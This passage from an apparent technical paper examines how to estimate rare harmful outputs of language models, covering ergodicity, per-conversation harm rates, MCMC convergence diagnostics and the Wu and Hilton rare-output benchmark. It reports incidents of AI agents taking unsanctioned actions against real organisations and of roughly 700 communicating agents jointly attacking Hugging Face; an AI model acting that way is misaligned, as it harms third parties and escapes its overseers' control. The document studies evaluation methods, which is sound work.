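The only measured convergence times in the paper come from the toy model, a small network trained on a sequence of 40 zeros and ones. It reached its stationary distribution after about 300 steps at temperature 1 and after 30 at temperature 2, but had not reached it after a million steps at temperature 0.2. Lower temperatures make unlikely tokens rarer, and the chain can leave a familiar pattern only by sampling one.

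### Why the theorem doesn't describe deployed conversations

The chain in the theorem never stops, but a deployed conversation starts with only the developer's instructions and the user's message in its context, and usually ends long before the window is full. Windows shorter than K tokens have probability zero under the stationary distribution because the chain never returns to them. These include every state in a conversation that ends before the window fills.

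The stationary distribution is also the same for every prompt, because it describes what the model would write after the prompt had dropped out of the context window and lost all its influence. Most safety tests instead measure how a model responds to a particular request. In a real conversation, the user also keeps adding text, so the sequence depends on the user's behaviour as well as on the model.

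In *Locally Typical Sampling*, Meister, Pimentel and colleagues (2022) call a text-generating process ergodic if a single, sufficiently long sample is enough to work out its statistical properties. Models mark the end of a text with a special token. If the process stays in that end state permanently, as a finished conversation does, it can't be ergodic because it can't reach any other state. For their analysis, Meister and colleagues let the process continue after the end token, which makes a long run possible again but no longer matches a conversation that has finished.

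Two common decoding settings, top-p and top-k sampling, cause a further problem because they set to zero some probabilities that the proof needs to be positive. Top-p (nucleus) sampling keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, and rescales their probabilities. Top-k sampling does the same with a fixed number of the most probable tokens. If even one full window can no longer follow another within K tokens, ε is zero and the bound never falls below 1.

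For example, suppose a model has filled its context window with repetitions of one sentence and gives each next token of that sentence a probability of at least 0.95. With ordinary sampling, the model will eventually stop repeating it. With top-p at 0.9, only the expected token can be sampled at each step, so the repetition never ends. If a second sentence can trap the model in the same way, the chain has at least two stationary distributions, and its long-run average depends on which sentence it ends up repeating. Truncation doesn't always have this effect, but the theorem no longer rules it out.

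Repetition of this kind is a well-known fault in generated text. According to Meister and colleagues, both random sampling and methods that search for the most probable text tend to fall into repetitive loops eventually. In *From Self-Attention to Markov Models*, Ildiz et al. (2024) show mathematically that in their model of self-attention (the mechanism by which a language model weighs earlier tokens), generation can narrow to a few "winner" tokens that dominate the window. In *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, Geng, Mohamed and colleagues repeatedly fed a model's output back to it to be rephrased, or translated into another language and back. The text either settled into a small set of recurring versions or kept changing throughout the process.

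Early text could also determine later behaviour in a safety test, even without literal repetition. Suppose that in 5% of conversations a model complies with a harmful request at the start, and 60% of its later answers are harmful. In the other 95% it refuses at the start, and only 0.1% of its later answers are harmful. The harm rate over many conversations is about 3.1%. One very long conversation would give a stable estimate near either 60% or 0.1%, and continuing it would make the estimate more precise but no closer to 3.1%.

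### The argument that language models are non-ergodic

Marín (2025) claims in *A non-ergodic framework for understanding emergent capabilities in Large Language Models* that language models are non-ergodic systems altogether, which seems to contradict the theorem. The paper is mainly about why new capabilities appear suddenly as models grow, and its framework comes from theoretical biology. Its case for non-ergodicity starts from path dependence. A word early in a text can change the probabilities of everything after it, and the opening of a story limits how the story can continue. Marín concludes that the average over time in one run need not equal the average over many runs.

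Path dependence alone doesn't make a process non-ergodic. The two-state chain of safe and harmful outputs depends strongly on its past, yet it is ergodic. Zekri and colleagues' chain allows the next token to depend on every word in the window and is still ergodic under their assumptions. Ergodicity fails only if the influence of early text lasts forever.

Marín also cites Meister and Cotterell's finding that models learn only some of the statistical tendencies of human language. This finding concerns how the model's distribution differs from the human one, not whether a single run covers the model's own distribution. A model that matches human language poorly could still cover its own distribution quickly.

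The section that presents this evidence relies on such observations and on analogies with living systems, and doesn't compare a time average with an average over runs. A direct test would start many conversations from the same opening, continue each for thousands of messages, and check whether the harmful share in each approaches the same value. If the shares stayed far apart, one conversation of that length could not be used to estimate the harmful share across many. This would not prove that the model is non-ergodic, since the shares might agree after a million times more text, but that possibility would not help an evaluator with a finite budget.

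Marín's practical conclusion that averages over one run can mislead is therefore sound, but the argument for it is weak. Better reasons are that conversations end and that early influences fade slowly.

### Whole conversations as the unit

Discarding the early steps helps with a sampler but is wrong for a deployed conversation, because the evaluator also wants to measure the start. Discarding the first thousand messages would remove almost everything that users see.

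Running many separate conversations avoids the question of mixing. The evaluator draws each opening prompt independently, starts each conversation with a fresh context, including for any second model that plays the user, and lets no information pass between conversations. The conversations are then independent, however strongly the messages within each are correlated, and the ordinary law of large numbers applies to any score computed once per conversation. This holds even if the decoding setting removes tokens or the model gets stuck in a loop, because a new conversation always begins. If several conversations share an opening prompt, the evaluator has to group them by prompt, as with repeated answers.

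The share of conversations with at least one harmful message is the simplest such score. Each conversation counts as 0 or 1, so the usual intervals for proportions are valid. A rate per message takes more care, because conversations differ in length. It is a ratio of two averages:

harm rate per message = (average number of harmful messages per conversation) / (average number of messages per conversation).

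Suppose an evaluator runs 100 conversations with the following results.

| Conversations | Messages in each | Harmful messages in each |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 5 | 0 |
| 16 | 30 | 0 |
| 4 | 30 | 25 |

Of the 1,000 messages, 100 are harmful, so the rate per message is 10%. The share of conversations with any harm is 4%. Averaging the harmful fraction of each of the 100 conversations gives 3.3%. This is the chance of getting a harmful message if we pick a conversation at random and then pick a message at random within it, so messages in short conversations count for more.

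The standard error of the ratio has to allow for randomness in both averages. Write H for the number of harmful messages in a conversation, L for its length, R for the estimated rate per message, and N for the number of conversations. Then

SE = √[ Σ(H − R × L)² / (N × (N − 1)) ] / (average of L),

with the sum running over conversations. The term H − R × L is the number of harmful messages in a conversation minus the number expected at the overall rate. In the example, it is −0.5 for each short conversation, −3 for each long harmless one and +22 for each harmful one. The four harmful conversations contribute 1,936 of the total sum of 2,100.

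The standard error is 4.6 percentage points, compared with 0.95 if the 1,000 messages are treated as independent. The messages therefore provide about as much information about the rate as 42 independent ones would. The 4.6-point figure is Miller's clustered standard error with conversations as the clusters, apart from the factor N/(N − 1) in the variance. The 95% interval runs from about 1% to 19%, but it is only a rough guide because it is based on just four harmful conversations.

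The rate per message also depends on when users end the conversation. Suppose the harmful messages in the four bad conversations begin at the sixth message, and the users leave as soon as they get one. The test then has 904 messages, four of them harmful, and the rate per message drops from 10% to 0.44%. The model is just as likely as before to start producing harm, and the share of conversations with harm is still 4%. A rate per message is hard to interpret without knowing how long the conversations are and whether harm makes them longer or shorter.

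### Runs that influence one another

Agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks over many steps, raise the same questions on a larger scale. One run is a complete attempt at a task and may contain hundreds of actions. The *Incident Report*, published in August 2026 by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people or organisations, in 10 of 122 runs of a cybersecurity task.

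The 19 actions in 122 runs average 0.16 per run, but this is not the probability that a run includes at least one such action, because several actions came from the same runs. AISI states that the 19 cases were not separate incidents and that most arose from one sustained line of activity by a single agent. With runs as the unit, the rate is 10/122, or 8.2%, with a 95% Wilson interval of about 4.5% to 14.4%.

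The total covers seven models, but only two took any of the actions. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them across nine runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 20.9% | 11.4% to 35.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2.9% | 0.5% to 14.5% |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 8.0% |
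| All | 122 | 10 | 8.2% | 4.5% to 14.4% |

The 8.2% figure is therefore an average weighted by how many runs each model happened to get. More runs of Mythos 5 would probably have raised that average without any change in the models.

All these intervals assume that the runs were independent, but earlier runs influenced some later ones. If that influence halved the effective number of runs, the overall interval would widen to about 3.6% to 17.8%. The published counts are not enough to estimate the real effect. AISI also ran the agents with open internet access and with the developers' misuse filters switched off, which it says does not reflect how the models are released to the public. The numbers come from a single evaluation, which AISI reported because something had gone wrong in it, so they can't be used as a typical rate for evaluations, let alone for ordinary use.

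Dependence between agents was much stronger in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents had communicated with one another and that about 700 of them took part. For these counts, the usual formula for independent trials would give a failure rate of 58% with a standard error of 1.4 percentage points.

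That precision is spurious because the agents exchanged information and worked together on the same attack, so one agent's participation made another's more likely. Using the design effect, 1,200 agents in one group with a correlation of only 0.1 between them have an effective sample size of about 10, which falls to 1 if the correlation is 1. The data can't show where in this range the true value lies, because estimating the correlation requires several separate groups and the incident provides only one.

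The denominator is also a problem, because METR analysed only the agents that had communicated, out of tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched. The 700 participants would be 3.5% of the total if OpenAI launched 20,000 agents, and 1.4% if it launched 50,000. The 58% describes how widely the attack spread among agents already in contact with one another. It doesn't estimate how often an agent launched on its own would attack anything, or how often a group of agents would start such an attack.

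To estimate the second of these rates, an evaluator would need to run many groups of agents, each isolated from the others, and count the groups in which an attack occurred. If no attack occurred in twenty groups, the 95% upper bound would be about 14% per group, whether each group had ten agents or a thousand. The bound would hold only for groups of the size tested, because a larger group has more agents that can find a way to attack and more that can join once one does.

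## Convergence checks that pass when the sampler has failed

An evaluator who uses MCMC to reach rare outputs has to check whether the chain has mixed, which isn't necessary when running separate conversations. Evaluators usually rely on convergence diagnostics, which are statistics computed from the sampler's output to detect that a chain has not yet mixed. A failed diagnostic is good evidence of a problem, but a pass is much weaker evidence that the chain has mixed, because a chain can pass the usual checks after missing half of its target distribution.

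*MCMC Can See Can't See* (Matsui Smola, 2026) gives an example in which the target is an equal mixture of two Gaussian clouds in ten dimensions. Each cloud has a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, and their centres are 16 standard deviations apart. Midway between the centres, the density is about 2.5 × 10^−14 times its value at either one. Four chains start near the centre of the same cloud and take 20,000 steps each, using a version of Metropolis-Hastings with proposals shifted towards regions of higher density. None of the chains reaches the other cloud.

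A common rule is to accept the output if R-hat is below 1.01 and the effective sample size is above 200. Over 30 repetitions, the largest R-hat for any coordinate was 1.0023 and the smallest effective sample size was 4,858, so every repetition passed. Matsui Smola cites recent papers in *Nature* and *Science* that still rely on a few checks of this kind.

Suppose the points in the unvisited cloud stand for harmful outputs. The true harm rate is then 50%, but all four chains estimate it as 0%. A single independent draw, scored 0 or 1, would also be off by 50 percentage points, so the 80,000 steps estimate the harm rate no better than one such draw.

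### What R-hat compares

Vehtari, Gelman and colleagues (2019), in *Rank-normalization, folding, and localization*, define R-hat for chains of N draws each as

R-hat = √{ [ (N − 1)/N × W + B/N ] / W },

where W is the average of the variances within the chains and B/N is the variance of the chain averages. If the chains cover the same distribution, their averages nearly agree, B/N is small, and R-hat is close to 1.

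Suppose two chains produce 1,000 texts each, and a judge scores every text from 0 (harmless) to 10. The scores within each chain have a variance of 4.

| | Chain averages | W | B/N | R-hat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chains in different regions | 2 and 8 | 4 | 18 | 2.3 |
| Chains in the same region | 2.0 and 2.1 | 4 | 0.005 | 1.0001 |

In the first row, the numerator is 0.999 × 4 + 18, or about 22. Dividing by 4 and taking the square root gives 2.3. In the second row, R-hat would be 1.0001 even if half of the target's texts scored around 8 and neither chain had found them. *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) points out that the formula has no term for the target.

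Vehtari and colleagues recommend running at least four chains from widely spread starting points and requiring an R-hat below 1.01 and an effective sample size above 400. They found that R-hat could fall below the older threshold of 1.1 well before the chains converged. They also split each chain in half and treat the halves as separate chains, so that drift within a chain appears as a difference between its halves.

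They also fixed a weakness in the R-hat formula. In 1,000 simulations, they gave one of four chains a third of the variance of the others, as if it had failed to explore the extremes. The older R-hat stayed well under 1.1 every time because the chain averages still agreed. Their version also computes R-hat on each draw's distance from the median, which reveals the difference in variance.

A low R-hat doesn't show that an average is precise. In Roy (2019), *Convergence diagnostics for Markov chain Monte Carlo*, R-hat fell below 1.1 within 100 steps on a target distribution with a mean of 1. At that point one chain's average was 1.109, with a standard error of 0.111.

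### Geweke's test, trace plots and autocorrelation

Geweke's test checks for drift within one chain. It takes the average of the first 10% of the steps, subtracts the average of the last 50%, and divides by a standard error that allows for autocorrelation. A result beyond about ±1.96 suggests the chain was still moving away from its starting point. A chain that stays in the wrong region throughout will still pass the test.

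A trace plot shows the sampled value at every step. A trend means the chain is still drifting, and long flat stretches mean it keeps rejecting proposals. But *A First Course in Monte Carlo Methods* (2024) warns that steady fluctuation can be misleading, because a chain stuck in one region may also fluctuate steadily.

Autocorrelation estimates, which are used to calculate the effective sample size, need a long chain. The emcee tutorial advises against trusting an estimate of the autocorrelation time τ from fewer than about 50τ samples. Even with a long chain, the estimate measures only how fast the chain moves within the regions it has visited.

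These checks can disagree, so an evaluator who runs only Geweke's test can miss a problem that the others make obvious. Roy ran a sampler on the same target, but with a proposal that rarely suggested large values. When the chain reached a large value, it tended to get stuck there. After 1,000 steps it passed Geweke's test with a score of 0.605, although the trace plot had flat stretches and the autocorrelation was still substantial at a lag of 50 steps. R-hat, computed from four such chains, was above 16 after 2,000 steps. After about 324,000 steps, the average was still only 0.778, compared with the target's mean of 1.

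The usual convergence checks can all pass on a failed sampler if the chains start in the same place. Roy ran four chains for 30,000 steps each on a target with six separate peaks. When two chains started at one peak and two at another, the trace plots showed the disagreement. When all four started at the same peak, each passed Geweke's test and R-hat fell below 1.1 within 3,000 steps. A further check, which compared one chain's output with the target density, estimated that the chain had missed 88% of the target.

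### Why no finite checklist is enough

Matsui Smola proves that no finite list of diagnostics can certify convergence, even when each diagnostic compares the chain's exact average of some quantity with the target's exact average, without sampling error. For every such list, there is an ergodic chain with the right target, and a starting distribution, for which every comparison shows exactly zero difference at every step although the chain has not converged.

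To begin the proof for m diagnostics, we choose m + 2 separate regions of the target and raise or lower the probability of each by its own percentage. These m + 2 percentages are the unknowns. Keeping the total probability at 1 and the m averages unchanged gives m + 1 linear equations. Because there are more unknowns than equations, there is always a solution in which the percentages are not all zero. The altered distribution differs from the target and passes every diagnostic.

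For example, suppose a target contains three equally likely kinds of text, which are 100, 200 and 300 tokens long, and the only diagnostic is average length. Changing the probabilities from 33.3% each to 43.3%, 13.3% and 43.3% keeps the average at 200 tokens. If the 200-token texts are the harmful ones, the harm rate has fallen from 33.3% to 13.3%. Monitoring the variance of the lengths as well would expose this change, but if there were a fourth kind of text, the probabilities could change without affecting either the average or the variance.

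The proof then shows that such an error can persist. As in the earlier two-state example, the chain either keeps its state or, with a fixed probability, draws a new one from the target. Each step shrinks all the errors by the same proportion, so they keep cancelling in every diagnostic but never reach zero. If the probability of a new draw is 0.02, the harm rate in the example is still only 30.7% after 100 steps.

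The theorem does not show that such errors are common. The starting distribution has to match the checklist exactly, which would be an odd coincidence in practice. R-hat and Geweke's test fail far more easily, because they compare parts of the output with one another instead of with the target. Matsui Smola splits the chains' average squared error into two parts:

average squared error = (error of the chains' average)² + average squared difference between each chain and that average.

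The average squared error across chains is the squared error of their mean plus the variance between them, and R-hat responds only to the variance. Suppose the true harm rate is 50% and all four chains give 0%. The average squared error is 0.25, all from the error of the mean, so R-hat does not detect it. If two chains give 0% and two give 100%, the average squared error is again 0.25, but it all comes from variance between chains, so R-hat reveals the problem. Longer runs make the diagnostics more accurate and give the chains more time to find the missing region, but a pass still does not prove that they found it.

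### What additional diagnostics buy

More diagnostics do help under further assumptions. Matsui Smola measures the remaining error by the maximum mean discrepancy, the largest difference between the chain's average and the target's average over a family of functions of limited size. The main assumption is that the error is bounded by a known radius R and lies mostly in the directions along which the target varies most. A direction here is one independent way in which two distributions can differ. The best m diagnostics then leave a worst-case hidden error of

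R × λ^r,

where λ is the target's variance along the most variable direction that remains unmonitored, and r describes how strongly the assumption limits errors in low-variance directions. In a test on points around a circle, with R = 0.1, this worst case is about 0.11/(m + 2). Eight diagnostics leave a possible error of 0.011, and 98 leave 0.0011.

How quickly a sampler's errors shrink can help in choosing what to monitor. Suppose two errors start at the same size, and each step multiplies one by 0.99 and the other by 0.9. After 100 steps, 37% of the first remains and less than 0.003% of the second, so a diagnostic for the second adds almost nothing. For reversible samplers, such as Metropolis-Hastings, with a clear gap between the directions in which error shrinks slowly and those in which it shrinks quickly, Matsui Smola proves that monitoring the slow directions becomes nearly optimal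 as sampling continues.

Trial runs can be used to estimate these directions. In one test, extending each trial chain from 4,096 to 16,384 steps cut the median angle between the estimated and true slow directions from 55.8° to 5.1°. But trial runs can't reveal a slow direction if they all miss the same region. In the two-cloud example, the slowest change is the move from one cloud to the other, and none of the chains moved between them.

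Matsui Smola also gives a bound on the total error:

maximum mean discrepancy ≤ √(M² + U²).

M bounds the error in the monitored directions, including the uncertainty of the readings, and U bounds the error in all other directions. The bound is anytime-valid, meaning that with a chosen probability, such as 95%, it holds at all inspections simultaneously. The evaluator can therefore check repeatedly and stop as soon as the bound is low enough.

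The bound held at all 18 inspections in each of 500 repetitions on five regression problems. Its final value was between 0.053 and 0.056 when the evaluator knew the variances needed for U, but about 0.37 when the evaluator had to estimate them. Each repetition used 16,384 independent chains and 65,536 independent draws from the target, and an evaluator who could make that many independent draws would have little need for a chain.

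A version that needs less computation but ignores the uncertainty in the estimates is unreliable. Matsui Smola applied it to 640 groups of 64 chains with a tolerance of 0.10, and 637 groups passed. In a separate check, the discrepancy exceeded the tolerance in 198 of those 637 groups, and the result was inconclusive for another 136.

Even a valid bound of 0.05 is too coarse for rare harms, just as a tolerance of 0.01 in total variation distance was. With the kind of function family used in these tests, a chain that misses only a set of harmful outputs with total probability 0.001 has a discrepancy of at most about 0.0014, so it would pass the stopping rule.

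### From continuous targets to text

The main theorem applies to continuous targets, which have infinitely many directions. Texts of limited length form a finite set, so a finite checklist could in principle be enough. If there are K possible texts, K − 1 well-chosen averages determine the whole distribution. Seven averages are enough for the eight texts possible with two tokens and three positions, but a vocabulary of 50,000 and ten positions give about 10^47 texts. A variant of the theorem needs only two more separate sets of positive probability than there are averages, so it covers every checklist that anyone could run on text.

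The known radius R is also a problem for text. If a chain starts from one particular text with probability p under the target, the usual choice of R is √(1/p − 1). A text of 100 tokens, each with probability 0.1, has p = 10^−100, so R is about 10^50 and the bound is useless.

An evaluator can't use the theorem's diagnostics to monitor the harm rate alone, because these diagnostics compare the chain's average with the target's. For the harm indicator (1 for a harmful output, 0 otherwise), the target's average is the harm rate that the evaluator is trying to find.

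Analysing the chain's transition rule instead of its output does not avoid the problem in general. *The Computational Complexity of Estimating Convergence Time* (Bhatnagar, Bogdanov and Mossel, 2010) studies chains on strings of bits, which can encode text. The diagnostic is given the transition rule, the starting state and a correct upper limit on the mixing time. It only has to distinguish chains that are close to their stationary distribution by some time from chains that are still far from it at a fixed multiple of that time. Under standard complexity-theory assumptions, no efficient algorithm can do this for every chain. This is a worst-case result, so a particular chain over texts may still be easy to analyse.

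### When no chain has produced harm

If every output so far is harmless, the harm indicator never varies, so R-hat, the autocorrelation and Geweke's statistic are all 0/0. The effective sample size is calculated from the autocorrelation, so it is undefined too.

The Raftery-Lewis diagnostic, which Roy also describes, is meant for sequences of 0s and 1s, but it has the same problem. It estimates how often the sequence switches between the two values and uses this to calculate how long the chain must run. To estimate the chance of leaving the harmful state, it divides the number of departures by the number of steps spent there, and both are zero if the chain has never entered that state.

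The minimum number of independent draws can be calculated without the sampler's output. Estimating a rate of 0.001 to within 0.0005, with 95% confidence, takes about 15,400 independent draws. For the earlier two-state chain, with an autocorrelation time τ of 99, that is about 1.5 million steps. The example's run of 100,000 steps was about 20 times as long as emcee's 50τ rule requires, yet it had a 13.5% chance of producing no harmful output.

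Checks on other quantities, such as text length or the model's probability for each text, might still all pass, but they give no information about harmful texts that no chain has reached.

R-hat remains uninformative after the first harmful outputs appear. Suppose four copies of the two-state chain run for 25,000 steps each, and only one produces any harm, in a single episode of 50 steps. Cutting the chains in half gives eight pieces of 12,500 steps, one of which is harmful for a fraction f = 0.004 of its length. For long chains, the formula for R-hat then simplifies to

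R-hat ≈ 1/√(1 − f),

however many harmless pieces there are. Here it is 1.002, which passes. The estimated effective sample size is roughly 2,000, which also passes. The harm estimate is 0.05%, half the true rate, and rests on one episode. R-hat would exceed 1.01 only if harm filled about 2% of that piece, or nearly 250 steps.

A judge that gives graded scores allows a somewhat better check. *On the use of a local R-hat to improve MCMC convergence diagnostic* (Moins, Arbel and colleagues, 2022) computes R-hat separately for different quantiles, so an evaluator could test whether the chains agree about the highest-scoring 1% of texts. Disagreement would be an early warning, but even if the chains agreed, the evaluator would learn nothing about scores higher than any chain had reached.

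### The case for diagnostics, and some stronger checks

Practitioners know that diagnostics can't prove convergence. *maybe its time to let the old ways die*, a 2019 post on Andrew Gelman's statistics blog, says R-hat is a diagnostic, not a proof, and recommends also checking the effective sample size and several plots. *Scalable Monte Carlo for Bayesian Learning* (2024) says diagnostics are widely and successfully used.

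Roy gives an example from a statistical model of where short-finned eels live in New Zealand. With the software's default settings, the trace plots showed three chains that barely overlapped and often stood still, because the algorithm accepted only 11% of proposals. To fix this, Roy raised the acceptance rate to about 40% and ran 30,000 steps. R-hat was then close to 1, but the chains still failed Geweke's test for some variables, so Roy ran another 40,000 steps, over which the chains passed.

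This reply is convincing for problems that show up in the output, such as slow movement, drift or disagreement, but a region that no chain has entered produces none of these signs. The same limit applies to an R-hat filter on story completions and to diagnostics computed from a model's internal activations, which later sections cover.

**Dispersed starts** can add to the output some regions that the chains would otherwise miss. An evaluator can start two chains from harmless texts and two from known harmful ones. If no chain leaves its region, the chains' harm averages are 0, 0, 1 and 1. Harm varies between chains but not within them, so R-hat is infinite and the failure is obvious. The pooled harm rate of 50% reflects the evaluator's choice of starting points. This check covers only kinds of harm that the evaluator already knows about.

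**Known-answer tests** use the sampler to estimate a quantity whose true value is known. If the target is the model's own distribution for a fixed prompt, the evaluator can read the probability of each possible first token directly from the model, choose a token with a probability near 0.001, and check whether the chain produces answers starting with it at that rate. For a modified target, the evaluator can use a vocabulary and length small enough to list every text and add up the exact harm rate. If the estimate is wrong, the sampler is faulty or the run was too short. A correct estimate is reassuring only if the real harmful texts are about as easy to reach as the test event.

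**Proven mixing bounds** avoid relying on the output at all. Roy gives one for a Metropolis-Hastings sampler that proposes each new state independently of the current one. If the target density is never more than C times the proposal density, the total variation distance from the target after n steps is at most

(1 − 1/C)^n.

In Roy's example C is 2, so the distance is below 0.01 after seven steps. The same bound applies to text if the chain proposes complete new outputs from the model and the target never makes an output more than C times as likely as the model does. With C = 1,000, the distance is below 0.01 after 4,603 steps. A tolerance of 0.0001 is more suitable for rare harms, and the distance falls below it after 9,206 steps. Chains that change only part of a text at each step do not meet the condition. For other samplers, Roy notes that such bounds can be hard to find or so conservative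 that they require far longer runs than necessary.

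## A random walk over prompts

Comparing a sampler's estimates with known answers is a more direct check than any convergence diagnostic. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) makes this comparison for about 5,900 rare events, and one of the methods it tests is a Metropolis-Hastings walk over prompts. The events are all of one simple kind, in which a random prompt makes a small language model give its highest score to one particular next token. Brute force can measure how often that happens, even at one in a billion.

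The model always outputs its top-scoring token, so all the randomness comes from the prompt. The quantity is therefore a harm rate over a distribution of prompts, with the chosen token standing in for harm. Such small rates matter because of the scale of deployment, and Wu and Hilton add that inputs that were rare in training can become common later, for instance when attackers look for jailbreaks.

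### The benchmark

The three models are transformers with one, two and four layers and a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens. The eight input distributions include strings of hexadecimal characters, fragments of Python code, random English words, random Spanish words, and a pattern such as "A for American R for Return". Prompts are 21 to 34 tokens long, and the token at each position is sampled independently of the others. Wu and Hilton developed their methods on four of the distributions and then tested the finished methods on the other four, with similar results.

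To get reference probabilities, the researchers ran each model on 2^32 (about 4.3 billion) random prompts from each distribution and counted how often each token ranked highest. For each model and distribution, they then picked 256 tokens with measured probabilities between 10^−9 and 10^−5, or all such tokens if there were fewer than 256.

Each estimation method was allowed roughly 2^16 (65,536) model calls. With that many ordinary random prompts, an evaluator would miss a token with probability 10^−5 about half the time, and one with probability 10^−7 more than 99% of the time.

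### How the walk works

Metropolis-Hastings importance sampling (MHIS) samples from a tilted version of the input distribution. Write p(x) for the probability of prompt x, S(x) for the model's raw score for the chosen token, and T for a temperature that sets the strength of the tilt and has nothing to do with decoding. The tilted distribution is

q(x) = p(x) × exp(S(x)/T) / Z,

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose there are only three kinds of prompt.

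| Kind of prompt | Share under p | exp(S/T) | Share under q | Expected in 1,000 draws | Draws divided by exp(S/T) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98.999% | 1 | 47.4% | 474 | 474 |
| Near miss | 1% | 100 | 47.8% | 478 | 4.78 |
| Produces the token | 0.001% | 10,000 | 4.8% | 48 | 0.0048 |

The tilt raises the share of successful prompts from one in 100,000 to about one in 21. To draw from q without knowing Z, MHIS walks from prompt to prompt:

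1. Draw a starting prompt from the input distribution.
2. Pick one position at random and compute the gradient of S there. For every token in the vocabulary, this gives a linear estimate of how the score would change if that token stood in that position.
3. Draw a replacement token with probability proportional to its probability under the input distribution times exp(g/T), where g is the token's entry in the gradient.
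4. Accept or reject the new prompt by the Metropolis-Hastings rule.
5. Repeat, discarding the first 1,024 steps as burn-in and recording the next 2,048.

Wu and Hilton adapted the gradient step from Greedy Coordinate Gradient, a method that searches for jailbreak prompts. The gradient only approximates how the score will change, and the acceptance step corrects for the error. If the score changed linearly, the gradient would predict every change exactly and the walk would accept every proposal. For example, suppose that at T = 1 the gradient predicts a rise of 3 in the score, but the actual rise is 1. If the gradient is the same at both prompts, the walk accepts the change with probability exp(1 − 3), or about 14%.

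The recorded prompts then need reweighting. The weight p(x)/q(x) equals Z × exp(−S(x)/T), which includes the unknown Z. Wu and Hilton estimate Z from the same walk, using the fact that the average of exp(−S/T) under q is 1/Z. The estimate becomes a ratio:

(sum of exp(−S/T) over recorded prompts that produce the token) / (sum of exp(−S/T) over all recorded prompts).

In the example this is 0.0048/(474 + 4.78 + 0.0048), or about 0.00001, the correct value. But the walk has to cover both ends of the table. If it never reaches a successful prompt, the estimate is zero. If it finds the successful prompts but never visits an ordinary one, the denominator falls to about 4.78 and the estimate is a hundred times too high. Wu and Hilton report that in practice the method of estimating Z made little difference and that most of the error came from other steps.

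A low T keeps the walk among high-scoring prompts, and a high T leaves it close to the input distribution. They tried nine values between 0.2 and 5 for each model and distribution, and kept the one that worked best on 100 tokens that were more common, with probabilities between 10^−5 and 10^−3.

MHIS ran 32 walks at once and recorded 2,048 prompts from each, or 65,536 in total, after a burn-in of 1,024 steps per walk. These prompts are strongly correlated because each step changes at most one token. In a prompt of 33 tokens, randomly choosing one position per step takes about 135 steps on average to select every position at least once. Even a walk that accepted every proposal would therefore replace its whole prompt only about 15 times in 2,048 steps, or about 490 times over all 32 walks. The effective sample size may be larger than this if only a few positions affect the score, but it could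 also be much smaller.

### Independent tokens and extrapolation

Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS) draws the token at each position independently, from a tilted distribution specific to that position. It doesn't use a random walk, so it needs no burn-in. A token's tilt depends on its average gradient at that position, which depends on the prompts drawn. ITGIS therefore draws 256 batches of 256 prompts and updates the averages after each batch. It can calculate the exact probability of drawing each prompt by multiplying the token probabilities across positions, so there is no unknown constant.

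ITGIS can't represent interactions between tokens. Wu and Hilton describe a model that favours the chosen token only when the prompt's last two tokens match. If 1,000 tokens are equally likely at both positions, one prompt in 1,000 has a matching pair, but no single token is better than any other on average, so ITGIS has no basis for upweighting any of them. MHIS computes its gradient at the current prompt, and that gradient may point to the token that would complete the pair.

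Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) doesn't look for successful prompts at all. It is a form of activation extrapolation, which records a model's internal activations on ordinary prompts and estimates how often they would fall in a region that none of the recorded ones may have reached. QLD has five steps:

1. Run the model on 65,536 random prompts and record the 512 numbers from which it computes its scores.
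2. Rescale these activations so that they are uncorrelated and have equal variance.
3. Find the point closest to the average activation at which the chosen token would win, and take the direction towards it.
4. Split each recorded activation into a part along this direction and a remainder.
5. Combine every part with every remainder and report the share of combinations in which the chosen token wins.

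This gives 65,536² (about 4.3 billion) synthetic activations, the same number as the prompts used to get the known answers. A sorting trick avoids going through them one by one.

QLD needs fewer prompts when the two parts contribute more evenly to the event. Wu and Hilton calculate how many it needs when the parts are independent and normally distributed. For an event with a probability of 10^−9, QLD needs about 32,000 prompts if both parts contribute equally and about 100,000 if one counts twice as much as the other. If only one part matters, QLD needs a billion, the same as ordinary sampling.

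QLD's weak point is that it assumes the parts are independent, when the rescaling only makes them uncorrelated. Suppose the model outputs the token when both parts are unusually large, and each is unusually large on one prompt in 1,000. QLD would estimate a probability of one in a million. The true probability could be zero, if the two are never large on the same prompt, or as high as one in 1,000, if they always are. A bigger sample doesn't remove this error. When Wu and Hilton gave QLD many more prompts, its accuracy improved at first but then levelled off, and it remained less accurate than the importance samplers.

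They remain interested in extrapolation because some events are hard to find but easy to estimate. Their example is a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input. The hash is a scrambled code designed to be irreversible, so nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a given hash, and importance sampling would return zero. Treating the output as random still gives a good estimate of that hash's probability.

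### Results after calibration

Wu and Hilton scored the estimates with the Itakura-Saito loss. For a true probability P and an estimate E, it is

P/E − ln(P/E) − 1.

The loss is zero for a perfect estimate and depends only on the ratio of P to E, so errors on the rarest tokens count as much as errors on the others. It penalizes underestimates more heavily than overestimates. The loss is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low, 1.4 for one ten times too high, and infinite for an estimate of zero.

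Many of the methods often returned zero, so Wu and Hilton calibrated the estimates before scoring them. They replaced each estimate E with a × E^c + b and chose a, b and c to minimize the loss against the known answers, separately for each method and distribution. To avoid overfitting, they scored each token using values of a, b and c fitted on the other tokens. One baseline was the best single constant for all tokens, which represents ordinary sampling in which the event never occurs. Another fitted a roughly normal curve to the gap between the chosen token's score and the highest score.

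| Average loss over the eight distributions | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Normal curve | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| ITGIS | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
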